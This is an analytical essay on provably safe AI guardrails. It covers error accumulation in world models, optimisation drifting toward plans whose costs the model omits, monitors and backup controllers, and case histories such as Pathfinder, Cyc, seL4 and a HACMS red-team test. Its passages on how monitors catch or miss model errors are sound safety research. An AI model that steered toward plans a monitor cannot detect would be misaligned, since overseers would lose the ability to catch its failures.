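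The AI systems probably had the advantage because they wrote more and faster. They wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well for both humans and AI, and after adjusting for it, the researchers found no clear difference between the two. Accurate claims didn't persuade better than inaccurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

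Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers in text, and may not react as people do elsewhere. Still, an AI system that talks to the same people every week could renew the effect, so a model based on single conversations might underestimate its influence.

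People can also change their behaviour because they learn how a system works. The drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars do this, and pedestrians might too. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 steps out in front of an ordinary car, but one in 50 does so once people learn that automated cars always stop. On a journey past 200 pedestrians, the expected number who step out would rise from 0.2 to 4, so a probabilistic model based on the old data would underestimate it by a factor of 20.

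The nondeterministic proof would still hold, because it assumed from the start that any pedestrian might step out, but the car would have to stop more often. This is an important advantage, since Dalrymple and colleagues say designers should assume that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations. Developers can retrain a predictive model on people's new behaviour, but until they do, it may be wrong just when the system is having its greatest effect.

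### Implications for the four positions

The forecasting evidence arguably gives the most support to broad learned theories. Their supporters want a model that is uncertain when it should be, and Vivalt's results suggest that current models can partly do this for average human reactions. The persuasion study also helps their case. If a model had learned from human conversations alone that people respond to the number of factual claims, it might have predicted that a faster writer would be more persuasive. Scientist AI is supposed to find general mechanisms like this, although the researchers also had data on AI persuaders when they tested this one.

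A guardrail needs far more reliable estimates, however. Even if all of Vivalt's 1,459 results had fallen within some wider range and the questions had been independent, this would show with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about one in 490 results fall outside that range. Questions from the same paper aren't independent, so the real evidence would be weaker. A guardrail that must keep the risk of serious harm below one in 10,000 would need a much larger test, or a theory that gives good reason to trust its estimates of rare events.

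Modeling people's behavior as nondeterministic fails for advice, and a general assistant can't avoid affecting people's decisions. This supports the case for a near-complete model. The forecasts of average effects give some hope that a coarse model of society could be accurate enough to be useful. But a model that represents only averages would miss the reader who takes twenty tablets, and nobody has derived a provable bound on how much a persuasive AI system can influence people.

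Human behaviour is partly predictable. GPT-6 Astra forecast the effects of treatments it had never seen with useful accuracy, and prediction remains difficult mostly for individuals, rare reactions and AI systems that behave in new ways. But none of this evidence would support a strong guarantee about how people will react to a new AI system. Centaur failed when it had to act alone, and the persuasive AI exceeded every human estimate.

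Supporters of narrow models can cite the pedestrian proof and similar proofs, which use a simple limit on what bodies can do instead of modeling psychology. They can also cite the AI that lost its advantage when researchers limited the speed and length of its output, since such limits may keep human reactions closer to those in existing data. But the restricted AI still matched coached elite debaters, and a company could run millions of copies at once.

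## How error and computing cost grow with breadth

A world model that includes people can predict harms that a narrower one misses, but some of its predictions about people will be wrong. The same is true of any other subject that engineers add. Extra breadth can therefore strengthen or weaken a guarantee, and it can also make finding the proof take too much computation.

### Errors over many steps

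The guarantee of (1 − ε)ⁿ that Dalrymple and colleagues calculate for a proof over n steps depends on a condition. At each step, ε must limit the chance that the model is wrong, given that it has been right so far. "Wrong" means that the world does something the model doesn't allow. The bound then follows in four steps:

1. The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε.
2. If it was right at the first step, it is right at the second with probability at least 1 − ε. It is therefore right at both with probability at least (1 − ε)².
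3. Repeating the argument, it is right at all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.
4. If it is right at every step, the world does only what the model allows, and the proof covers that. The system is therefore safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.0001, the guarantee is about 90 per cent after 1,000 steps and 37 per cent after 10,000. A grid controller that acts every five minutes takes 10,000 steps in about five weeks. For a 99 per cent guarantee over that period, its engineers would need an ε of about 0.000001.

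Without the condition "given that it has been right so far", the guarantee could be worthless, because the errors could fall at a different step in each of 10,000 possible runs. The model would then be wrong at any particular step in only one of those runs, but every run would contain an error.

The bound is also pessimistic because many errors do no harm. For example, a model can put a pedestrian on the wrong side of an otherwise empty street without causing the car to hit anyone.

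### Omitted causes and faulty parts

A model can be wrong because it omits a cause (omission error) or because it describes an included cause badly (inclusion error). Covering more causes reduces omission error but can increase inclusion error.

The table uses invented error rates for three versions of the world model in a controller that opens a dam's gates to keep the reservoir from overflowing. The error columns give the chance of each kind of error in any hour, and the guarantees cover 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The engineers know only about inclusion error, so they leave omission error out of the guarantee they state.

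| What the model covers | Omission error | Inclusion error | Stated guarantee | Correct guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and the dam's gates | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 90% | 33% |
| The same, plus snowmelt and a dam upstream | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 82% | 74% |
| The same, plus 20 minor influences, such as evaporation | 0.00005 | 0.001 | 37% | 35% |

Adding snowmelt and the upstream dam lowers the stated guarantee from 90 to 82 per cent but raises the correct one from 33 to 74. A buyer who compared only the stated figures would choose the worst model. Adding the 20 minor influences as well lowers the correct guarantee to 35 per cent, because they remove very little omission error and each brings a new chance of being wrong.

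Engineers can avoid inclusion error by giving evaporation a range wide enough to contain every possible rate. But 20 wide ranges may add up to so much uncertainty that the verifier can't approve any setting of the gates.

Omission error is hard to measure, since nobody can test a variable they haven't thought of. The best available evidence is probably how often similar models have failed because of variables missing from them.

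### Searching for high-scoring plans

The value of ε also depends on how the situations are chosen. If the dam's model leaves out a large cost in one plan out of every 1,000, a tester who tries 100 plans at random has about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. An AI system that compares 10,000 plans will come across about ten faulty ones, which will tend to get the best scores because a cost is missing. Ordinary optimisation, without any intention to deceive, may then lead the system to choose a faulty plan almost every time, even though the model is right about 99.9 per cent of plans.

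A broader model omits fewer harms, but it has more parts that can be wrong and more combinations of actions to search. Testers can estimate ε better by letting the system search for plans and then running small trials of the ones it ranks highest. A verifier can also reject plans for which several models make different predictions, although this won't catch an omission that all the models share.

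Bounding a model's worst error gives stronger protection than bounding only its average error. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, do this for learned models of vehicles, drones and small power networks. They take the largest difference between the learned model and the real dynamics at regularly spaced test points, then add an allowance for how much either could change between those points. The proof has to succeed with a margin that covers the total, so seeking out the model's errors within the tested region can't invalidate it.

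This method needs much more computing as the number of variables grows. Testing ten values of each variable takes 10,000 test points for four variables and a trillion for 12. The allowance also requires a known limit on how abruptly the real system can change. Zhou and colleagues take that limit from physics, but nobody has an equivalent limit for how abruptly a bank's depositors can change their behavior.

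### The cost of more variables

A model with 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion states. A computer that checks a billion states a second could check them all in about one second. With 60 variables, the same computer would need more than 36 years. With 300, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Verifiers rarely need to list every state. A Bayesian network, for example, records which variables directly affect which others, and with what probabilities. Computing exact probabilities from such a network is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every network, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Even approximating these probabilities to within a guaranteed error is NP-hard in general.

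Many networks are much easier. If 300 yes-or-no variables form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, the calculation needs about 300 small tables with four entries each. More generally, the time is roughly proportional to n × 2ʷ, where n is the number of variables and w, the treewidth, measures how tangled their connections are. A chain has a treewidth of 1. With 300 variables, a treewidth of 20 means about 300 million operations, which is easy, but a treewidth of 100 means more than 10³².

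Adding a subject to a world model takes little extra computation when the subject connects to the rest of the model through only a few variables. If an epidemic affects a power grid only through the demand for electricity, modeling the epidemic adds little to the computation needed to check the grid. Adding an economy in which thousands of prices affect one another takes much more computation.

Abstraction can also help, though it causes some false alarms. A proof may become possible if engineers can replace 300 variables with 30 coarser ones, just as the coarse water-tank model replaced exact depths with three levels.

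### Learned certificates

A verifier can also avoid following the system through its states by using a barrier certificate. This is a function B that gives every state a number, and Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, list three conditions for it:

- B is positive in every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative in every starting state.
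- Wherever B is zero, the system is moving in a direction that makes B fall.

A system that meets these conditions can't get from a starting state to an unsafe one, because it would have to cross the points where B is zero. For example, suppose a room's temperature T changes by −0.1(T − 20) degrees a minute. The room starts at 22°C or below, and 30°C or above is unsafe. The function B = T − 25 is at least 5 in the unsafe states and at most −3 at the start. At 25°C the temperature falls by half a degree a minute, so the room can never get hotter than that.

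A neural network can learn B for complicated systems. Ordinary training checks only sample points, so Kranzlmüller and colleagues train the network on whole regions of states. When the training error reaches zero, the three conditions hold everywhere and no separate proof is needed.

Experiments by Kranzlmüller and colleagues, and by Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, show that the size of system such methods can handle depends heavily on the system's structure.

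| Experiment | Method | Variables | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kranzlmüller and colleagues, 13 test systems | Training on whole regions | 2 to 9 | Success in all ten runs on every system |
| The same experiment, one family of systems | FOSSIL, an existing tool | 6 and 8 | Success in 70 and 80 per cent of runs |
| Alavi and colleagues, a population model | Two general methods | 2 and 3 | Success with two variables; no result within 12 hours with three |
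| The same paper, motorway traffic | Method for monotone systems | 1,000 | Success in about nine minutes |
| The same paper, a network of oscillators | Method for monotone systems | 13,659 | Success in about 13 minutes |

The two papers' results aren't directly comparable because Kranzlmüller and colleagues give their method each system's equations, whereas Alavi and colleagues can only query a simulator.

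A system is monotone if having more of something now never leads to less of anything later. On Alavi and colleagues' motorway, extra cars at one point never reduce the traffic elsewhere. If the most crowded state in a region stays safe, so do all the emptier ones, so the verifier needs to check only the extremes. For the population model with 100 variables, the method needed 107 samples, whereas one of the general methods would have needed at least 2¹⁰⁰. The number of samples grows this slowly only if the number of regions doesn't increase with the number of variables and "unsafe" means having too much of something.

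Many systems aren't monotone. For instance, more antibodies in the blood mean fewer viruses. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can form part of a larger monotone one, but the larger system may allow combinations that never occur in the real system, so the certificate may be harder to find or may not exist.

These models are narrow despite their many variables. The 13,659 oscillators are all the same kind of thing, while a hospital model with 50 variables could cover far more kinds. The number of variables is also a poor guide to difficulty. In Kranzlmüller and colleagues' tests, a system with two variables and complicated dynamics took 19 seconds on average, while one with nine variables took about one second.

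### Checking one part at a time

Large systems often consist of many similar parts, so a verifier can avoid checking the whole system at once. Zhou and colleagues consider a line of automated vehicles in which a small change of speed can grow into a traffic jam as it passes from one vehicle to the next. They give each vehicle a score for how far it is from its normal speed and spacing. They must then prove that each vehicle's next score is at most a weighted sum of its own present score and its neighbours', plus a term for outside disturbances, and that the weights add up to less than one.

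If the weights are 0.5 for the vehicle itself and 0.4 for the one in front, and no score is above 10, then, without new disturbances, no score will be above 9 at the next step or 8.1 at the one after. These limits are the same for five vehicles or 5,000. Each check involves one vehicle and its neighbours, and identical vehicles in equivalent positions can share a certificate. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) extends this sharing to systems in which parts react after a delay. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) applies a similar method to robots that must reach a goal while avoiding unsafe areas, and its tests include a team of four robots.

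Real vehicles are never quite identical, but Zhou and colleagues prove that, for certain kinds of model, a certificate that works at the extreme values of the vehicles' characteristics also works for everything in between. They can also add vehicles to the back of a verified line without rechecking the others, because each vehicle responds only to those ahead.

These methods take less computing to extend to a larger system than to a broader one. A line of vehicles has one or two kinds of part, but a model of a city has banks, hospitals, schools and power stations. Each kind needs its own certificate, and the connections between them also need checking. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, work out an algebra for combining such proofs but leave practical software to future work. Zhou and colleagues note that finding their kind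 of certificate is NP-hard even for one system.

### Monitors and backup controllers

Engineers can add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens. Ammann includes such monitors in the plans for ARIA's toolkit. If a monitor catches 99 in 100 model errors early enough for a backup to prevent harm, the rate of uncaught errors falls from one in 10,000 steps to one in a million. The guarantee over 10,000 steps then rises from 37 to 99 per cent.

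A monitor can detect the effects of a cause the model omits. If a dam's model leaves out snowmelt, the reservoir will rise faster than predicted, and an ordinary gauge will show it. But this works only if the missing cause changes something the monitor measures, and does so before the damage occurs. The monitor also has to catch the errors that a search for high-scoring plans tends to find, and these may be harder to notice than average errors.

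Broad models need more monitors, and these produce false alarms. If each of 100 monitors raises a false alarm once in 100,000 steps, false alarms will stop the system about once every 1,000 steps.

An alarm is useful only if the system can respond safely. In Dalrymple and colleagues' driving example, the backup system relies on weaker assumptions than the main one, and there may be several backup levels. Ammann describes certifying the main controller, the monitor and the backup as a single system. The proof then has to show that the backup can reach safety from every state in which the monitor might activate it.

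A car's brakes are such a backup. At 10 metres per second, the automated car described earlier can stop within 15 metres, including its reaction time, without identifying why its predictions failed. But the brakes still depend on the road. On ice that allows braking at only 1 metre per second squared, the same car needs 55 metres to stop, so a monitor has to measure the grip and slow the car down beforehand.

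There may be no reliable backup after an organism is released. If a company releases 1,000 engineered bacteria and they double every day, there will be about a trillion after 30 days. If a clean-up then kills 99.9 per cent of them, the survivors will replace the loss in about ten days. The designers could build in a genetic switch that kills the bacteria on command, but if it fails in one cell in 100 million, about 10,000 of the trillion will survive, and they may pass the defect on to their descendants. While the bacteria are still in a sealed tank, the company can kill them all with heat. It loses that backup when it releases them, so the model has to be right about what will happen afterwards.

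Published text raises the same problem more quickly. The publisher can delete a dangerous recipe from its website, but others may already have copied it, and readers can't be made to forget it. A correction may help if the text contained a mistake, but not if the recipe works. Holding the text for review or showing it to a few trusted readers must happen before publication, when the harm is still only a prediction.

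### Shorter runs and ranges of probability

Running a system for a short time and then verifying it again does not by itself stop error from accumulating. Ten runs of 1,000 steps contain as many steps as one run of 10,000, so if ε stays at 0.0001, the guarantee for the whole period is still 37 per cent. Shorter runs help only if people use the breaks to measure the state of the world, correct the model or stop the system. If they learned enough to halve ε after every run, the guarantee for all ten runs would be about 82 per cent. The harm also has to be visible by the time of the review, unlike the bank failure in the investment-fund example.

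Engineers can also use ranges for values they are unsure of, as davidad proposed for the Open Agency Architecture. Ammann wants ARIA's tools to handle this "Knightian" uncertainty as well as ordinary probabilities.

Expressing probabilities as ranges prevents false precision, but the ranges widen quickly when a model combines many uncertain parts. For example, if an accident requires three independent failures, each with a probability between 1 and 10 per cent, the probability of the accident is between one in a million and one in 1,000. An engineer who used a single estimate of 3 per cent for each failure would get about one in 37,000 and approve the system under a limit of one in 10,000. The verifier would reject the system because the range extends beyond that limit. If the failures might not be independent, the probability of the accident could be as high as 10 per cent.

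Ranges therefore need evidence for their limits, and often for independence. Without that evidence, a very broad model may avoid overstating certainty, but almost nothing could be approved using it.

### Chaos and the weather

In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is useless. Detailed weather forecasts, for example, lose most of their value after about two weeks. A bound on such a system can remain true long after a forecast has failed, although critics sometimes conclude that nobody can guarantee anything about chaotic systems.

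A simple rule shows how. Start with a number x between 0 and 1, and repeatedly replace it with 4x(1 − x). A small error roughly doubles at each step on average, so an error of one in a million typically makes the prediction useless after about 20 steps. But

4x(1 − x) = 1 − (2x − 1)²,

which is between 0 and 1 whenever x is. The number therefore stays in that range forever, even though nobody can predict where in the range it will be.

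Weather has similar limits. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January because the days are longer and the Sun is higher. An engineer designing a roof needs to know the limit on the weight of snow, but not when the snow will fall. The safety proof for the drone didn't depend on predicting any gust. Frequent measurement also helps. If errors double every day, they grow by only about 3 per cent in an hour, so a controller that measures the wind every hour never has to rely on a distant forecast.

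These bounds still need justification, and past records may not be enough. In June 2021, the Canadian village of Lytton reached 49.6°C, 4.6 degrees above the national record before that heatwave. A controller proved safe only up to the old record would have had no safety guarantee at that temperature.

Chaos is a greater problem for specifications that compare what happens to each person with and without the AI system, like the sample one in ARIA's 2024 thesis. If the system sends a lorry across a country, the disturbed air may change which towns storms hit months later. The storms would then hurt some people who would otherwise have been safe, and spare others. Such a specification could therefore rule out almost any action over a long enough period. A better specification would compare the overall probability of harm with and without the system, because the lorry changes where the storms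 go without making them more likely.

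## What explicit models have covered so far

Researchers have built explicit models of diseases, common sense, software, aircraft and living cells since at least the 1980s. These projects give some idea of how much work it takes to make a model broad and how well anyone could check the results.

### Pathfinder and the lymph nodes

Pathfinder used a Bayesian network to help pathologists identify diseases from lymph-node tissue seen under a microscope. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (Heckerman, 1991) describes how Heckerman and one expert, Bharat Nathwani, built the fourth version, which covers 63 diseases and 108 features, such as dead cells or an unusual number of large cells.

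The network needed 74,854 probabilities. To avoid asking for each one, Heckerman let the expert group diseases for which a feature was equally likely. The amount of dead tissue, for instance, depends mainly on how aggressive a disease is, so equally aggressive diseases could share one set of figures. That left 13,736 probabilities, which the expert supplied in 39 hours, or about one every ten seconds. Working out the variables and the links between them took another 43 hours. The two men did this by comparing two diseases at a time, after failing to draw the whole network at once.

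These structured comparisons also reminded the expert, a leading specialist in a narrow field, of some of the relevant features he had left out of the previous version because he hadn't thought of them.

Checking the network was harder than filling it in. Heckerman's theorem showed when the pairwise comparisons combine into a valid network, but it required every probability to be above zero, and many of Pathfinder's were zero. The expert therefore spent more than eight hours inspecting the combined network, a task he called "quite painful". Late changes also introduced errors, because raising one probability from zero can require other probabilities that nobody has supplied.

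Heckerman tested the system on 53 real cases. Another pathologist entered what she saw, and the expert who had supplied the system's probabilities rated its results from 0 to 10 without knowing which version had produced them. The new version averaged 8.94, compared with 7.99 for an older one that treated the features as independent. Because the ratings measured agreement with that expert, the test could not reveal whether he was wrong about a disease.

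Pathfinder also assumes that each patient has exactly one of the listed diseases, as *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (2013) points out. *A Combination of Cutset Conditioning with Clique-Tree Propagation in the Pathfinder System* (2013) defends assuming a single disease because diseases that occur together almost always affect different nodes or different parts of a node. Assuming that the disease is on the list is riskier. If a patient had a 64th disease, Pathfinder would still divide 100 per cent of the probability among the 63 listed diseases, all of them wrong, much as the guardrail without a theory about soil bacteria did with its theories in the fungicide example.

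Heckerman recalls in *Heckerthoughts* (2023) that the first version worked so well that he and two colleagues founded a company to cover every type of tissue. Their method suited that plan, but each tissue would need its own features and diseases, and its own expert willing to help.

### Internal medicine in QMR-DT

Quick Medical Reference (QMR) was much broader. *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets* (Henrion, 2013) describes a version from around 1990 that covered 576 of the roughly 750 diseases in internal medicine. It linked them to more than 4,000 findings, such as symptoms and laboratory results, and took about 25 person-years of work. The QMR-DT project turned this knowledge into a Bayesian network.

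To make such a broad network manageable, the researchers simplified it drastically. Every disease and finding is either present or absent, and the basic version treats diseases as independent of one another, although diabetes, for example, makes heart disease more likely. When a patient has several diseases that can cause the same finding, the network combines them with this rule:

P(finding absent) = (1 − l) × Π(1 − p_d)

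The product runs over the patient's diseases. Here p_d is the chance that disease d alone produces the finding, and l is the chance that the finding appears without any of them. If l is 0.01 and the patient has two diseases whose p_d values are 0.3 and 0.5, the finding is absent with probability 0.99 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 35 per cent.

The rule greatly reduces the number of probabilities needed. *Problem Formulation as the Reduction of a Decision Model* (2013) counts 40,740 links for 4,040 findings in one version, or about ten per finding. For a finding with ten causes, a full table needs 1,024 probabilities, whereas the rule needs 11. The term l also allows for causes outside the model, though it doesn't identify them or indicate how dangerous they might be.

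The network's probabilities for the diseases themselves came from about 192,000 patients discharged from American hospitals in 1984, according to *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network* (2013). These probabilities would mislead a family doctor, because most people who see one aren't ill enough to go to hospital. The network's operating domain was therefore narrower than its list of diseases suggests.

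Computation was also an obstacle. An exact diagnosis from 12 findings took about ten minutes on a Macintosh of the time, and the time grew exponentially with the number of findings. If each extra finding doubles the time, a computer 10,000 times as fast can handle only about 13 more findings in the same ten minutes. QMR-DT had nine times as many diseases as Pathfinder but left out most of the dependencies that Heckerman had worked hard to capture.

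### Cyc and common sense

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give computers the knowledge that people take for granted. *Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016) reports that the original plan was to spend ten years encoding 400 encyclopedia articles, along with everything a reader must already know to understand them. Four decades into the project, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) put the total at tens of millions of hand-written assertions and 2,000 person-years of work.

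Cyc's staff looked for facts that writers leave unsaid. For example, if a writer says that someone led a horse into a barn while "its head" was still wet, readers know the head is the horse's because barns don't have heads. The staff generalised such facts as far as they could and wrote them in formal logic. One rule about biological classification replaced about 100 million rules like "no moose is a mouse". It says that two kinds of living thing have no members in common unless one is a subtype of the other. This is the best evidence from Cyc that a broad model can need fewer rules than its breadth suggests.

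Cyc can display every step of an argument and the origin of every rule it used, so a person can audit any single answer. But almost all the rules are true only by default. For example, parents usually love their children, and people usually smile when they are happy, so Cyc concludes that a father watching his daughter's first steps is probably smiling. Small errors accumulate over the steps of an argument, as they do in a safety proof. Cyc often produces arguments of about 100 steps, although some of those steps, such as arithmetic, are certain.

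Extending Cyc required new reasoning software as well as new facts. Its general theorem prover was so slow that it timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and the team eventually switched it off. Cyc now uses more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, and a new application may need another. Larger teams generally produced less in total because the work lost coherence and there were more layers of management, so a much bigger budget might not have helped.

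Davis presumes that nearly all of Cyc's assertions are true, since people wrote them by hand. Coverage is difficult to measure because nobody has a list of all common sense to compare Cyc's assertions with. Newcomers find Cyc hard to use and even harder to inspect. *Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2016) quotes Davis and Marcus as saying that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc.

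Customers paid for Cyc for decades, so some of them evidently found it useful. Liu's critical history, *Cyc*, estimates that the project cost 200 million dollars and finds no evidence of general intelligence. By that estimate, Cyc cost far less than the Large Hadron Collider, so davidad's budget for a near-complete model would have paid for many Cycs. Cyc is strong evidence against writing such a model by hand. It is weaker evidence about a model made largely by AI, and it was never designed to provide the probabilities of physical events that a safety guarantee needs.

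### seL4 and the cost of proof

Engineering has a better record, even without machine-checked proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4 per cent a decade. The models behind that improvement covered loads and materials, but not people's reasons for crossing the bridges.

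The verified kernel seL4 shows how much work a full proof can take. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, and the proof has 200,000 lines. The project took about 25 person-years, including research and new tools. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes an operating system built on seL4, puts the one-off engineering at about 12 person-years, or $350 per line of code.

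A computer checked the proof, so nobody has to read all 200,000 lines, but people do have to check what the theorem states and assumes. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C code and left out the assembly and start-up code. It also assumed that the hardware and the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, worked correctly. Later proofs covered the machine instructions themselves, access control and the flow of information between programs, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). But seL4 is deliberately small, and *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) notes that complex parts such as memory management lie outside the kernel and its proof.

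*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) cites a study of seL4 and other large projects in which the length of a proof grew with the square of the length of the statement proved. *QED at Large* (2020) reports that effort on seL4 grew in proportion to the length of the proof. Together, these findings imply that a specification ten times as large as seL4's would take about 100 times the work, or about 1,200 person-years instead of 12. Ten separate components of seL4's size would take 120 person-years, plus the work of connecting them.

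The extrapolation is rough because the data come from a handful of projects, but it gives supporters of narrow models a strong practical argument. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* reaches the same conclusion and recommends small modules with narrow interfaces. But Donaldson quotes members of the seL4 team warning that such interfaces are "rarely small or stable".

Proofs also have to be updated when the code changes. When the team added one feature to the kernel, re-verifying it took about a person-year. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report keeping the proof up to date through almost a decade of changes. They made those changes themselves, whereas someone maintaining a model of an economy would first have to notice that the economy had changed.

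### Attacks on a helicopter and advice to pilots

DARPA's HACMS programme tested whether software with such proofs could withstand attacks. Its engineers put seL4 and other high-assurance software into a small quadcopter and Boeing's Little Bird helicopter, and a "red team" of professional hackers then tried to break in. In one test, the team started with control of the software that ran the helicopter's camera. They could crash that software but couldn't reach the flight controls. Ammann also cites attacks on a manned helicopter, which the verified components withstood.

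This is stronger evidence than a proof alone because the red team could look for gaps between the model and the machine. But it covers only attacks through software, not risks such as a worn rotor or a pilot who believes a false radio message.

ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration, relies on pilots to follow its advice to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It takes this advice from a large table that engineers calculated in advance. In 2015, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins universities used a simplified model of two aircraft to prove conditions under which the advice is safe. They then compared these conditions with the table and found conflicts, so a proof about a narrow model helped identify possible faults in a real system for its designers to examine.

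The model assumes that pilots follow the advice within a certain delay and with at least a certain acceleration, and that the other aircraft's movement stays within limits. It doesn't try to predict what pilots think. How early a warning must come depends on these assumptions. Suppose two aircraft approach each other at the same height, and one pilot has to gain 100 feet. The pilot takes 5 seconds to react, then accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second squared until the aircraft is climbing at 25 feet per second. The acceleration takes 3.1 seconds and gains 39 feet, and the other 61 feet take 2.4 seconds, so the warning must come about 10.6 seconds ahead.

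If the pilot takes 10 seconds to react, the same warning is useless. If the other aircraft makes the same climb, the two never separate, however early the warning comes. The proof's guarantee therefore depends on pilot training and the rules for coordinating two aircraft, which its equations don't include.

### From the simplest bacteria to the human body

Biologists have tried to model everything inside a single cell. In 2012, Markus Covert's group at Stanford published the first such model, of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes. The model combined 28 smaller models of processes such as copying DNA and making proteins, each with its own kind of mathematics. The group took more than 1,900 measured values from over 900 publications, some of them about other bacteria.

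The model predicted whether the cell could survive the loss of a gene, and agreed with experiments 79 per cent of the time. The group also compared predicted and measured growth rates for bacteria with a missing gene, used the differences to estimate how fast certain enzymes work, and confirmed some of these estimates in the laboratory. These results are excellent for a research aid, but a guardrail that was wrong about one gene in five would be unusable.

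A 2020 model from the same laboratory covered *Escherichia coli*, a common and much better studied bacterium, but included fewer than half of its well-understood genes. Zaida Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois models a bacterium that scientists stripped down to 493 genes, dozens of which still have no known function. The group produced the simulation that Dickson cited, which covers 20 minutes in a very simple cell. Its more recent model follows the cell through a complete cycle of growth and division, about 105 minutes, and reproduces several measured quantities, including the time the cell takes to divide.

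In about 14 years, researchers went from modelling one very small cell to modelling another in more detail. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, hundreds of cell types, and an immune system that changes with experience. This pace of progress supports the sceptics' doubts about guaranteeing that a new molecule is harmless to people. Such a guarantee may not require simulating every cell, and AI may speed up the work, but no whole-cell model has come close to supporting such a guarantee.

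### Learned simulators and AI-written models

Learned simulators are much broader than any of these models. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generated a scene from a written description, let a user walk around in it at 24 frames per second, and kept it consistent for a few minutes. It could show a forest, a city street or a volcano without anyone writing rules for them.

Nobody can audit such a simulator by reading it, so it belongs to the lowest of Dalrymple and colleagues' levels that use a world model. It also predicts images, which contain no variable for poison in the water or money in a bank. In early 2025, researchers at INSAIT, a Bulgarian institute, and Google DeepMind compared videos from several generators with films of real physical experiments. They found that a video's visual realism was unrelated to how well it followed physics. Newer simulators may do better,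 but the finding is a reason not to judge a world model by how realistic its output looks.

Language models can also write explicit models. In a 2025 study, researchers had a language model write a small probabilistic program for each situation described to it, such as a sports tournament with unusual rules, and then calculated the answer from the program. These answers were closer to people's judgements than the language model's direct answers were. This approach covers a broad range of situations with many narrow models, each short enough for people to inspect. However, the language model still chooses which variables to include, so it can leave out an important one.

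Lenat and Marcus give an older example of how a language model can go wrong when writing formal logic. They asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to translate into Cyc's logic a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. In GPT-3's translation, the date touched the object. Current models are far better at formal languages, and a program could reject that particular mistake automatically, but no such program can detect that a grammatical rule has the wrong probability.

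A small, trusted program can check every step of a proof. Donaldson, who spent years trying to make verification work on large programs, thinks the best AI models of late 2025 were a sudden, large improvement. He had no experience of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, but used AI to make rapid progress on a sizeable proof about Turing machines. His account is personal, and ARIA funds his new project, Keystone, which will try to build verified software for running language models. Success at that scale would be much better evidence than one proof.

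### Breadth, auditing and labour

The table gathers the main figures. The times for Pathfinder leave out testing and refinement.

| System | Coverage | Size and labour | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 63 lymph-node diseases | 74,854 probabilities; 82 hours | Mean rating of 8.94 out of 10 from its own expert |
| QMR and QMR-DT | 576 diseases in internal medicine | Over 40,000 links; about 25 person-years | Estimated probabilities, with no guarantee |
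| Cyc | Common sense | Tens of millions of assertions; 2,000 person-years | Traceable arguments from rules that usually hold |
| seL4 | One operating-system kernel | 8,700 lines of C, 200,000 of proof; about 25 person-years | Machine-checked proof that 7,500 lines meet their specification |
| ACAS X proof | Two aircraft on a collision course | A few equations of motion | Machine-checked conditions for safe advice |
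| Whole-cell model of 2012 | 525 genes of one bacterium | 28 smaller models; over 1,900 measured values | 79 per cent agreement on which genes are essential |

Only seL4 and the ACAS X proof provide anything like the guarantee in Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, and both have narrow specifications. The broader systems provide estimates or arguments. This pattern supports the case for narrow models, although it partly reflects the builders' goals. Heckerman, for example, was aiming for accurate diagnoses rather than a proof.

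Breadth and auditability have occasionally increased together. Cyc's rule about living things covered more cases than the rules it replaced and was easier to check. Another example is CompCert, a verified compiler that Donaldson discusses. Its 42,000 lines include about 32,000 of proof, which a computer checks, and 4,000 that define what programs in each language mean. Someone who wants to know what the proof guarantees can concentrate on the 4,000, so the compiler could grow a great deal without giving them much more to read.

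The trick requires a short statement that a long piece of work must satisfy. A world model usually has no such statement, because its assertions are claims about the world, and somebody has to compare them with the world. In Cyc and QMR-DT, the part that needed human judgement grew as the model became broader. Nobody could audit Cyc's coverage, though a single answer stayed easy to audit.

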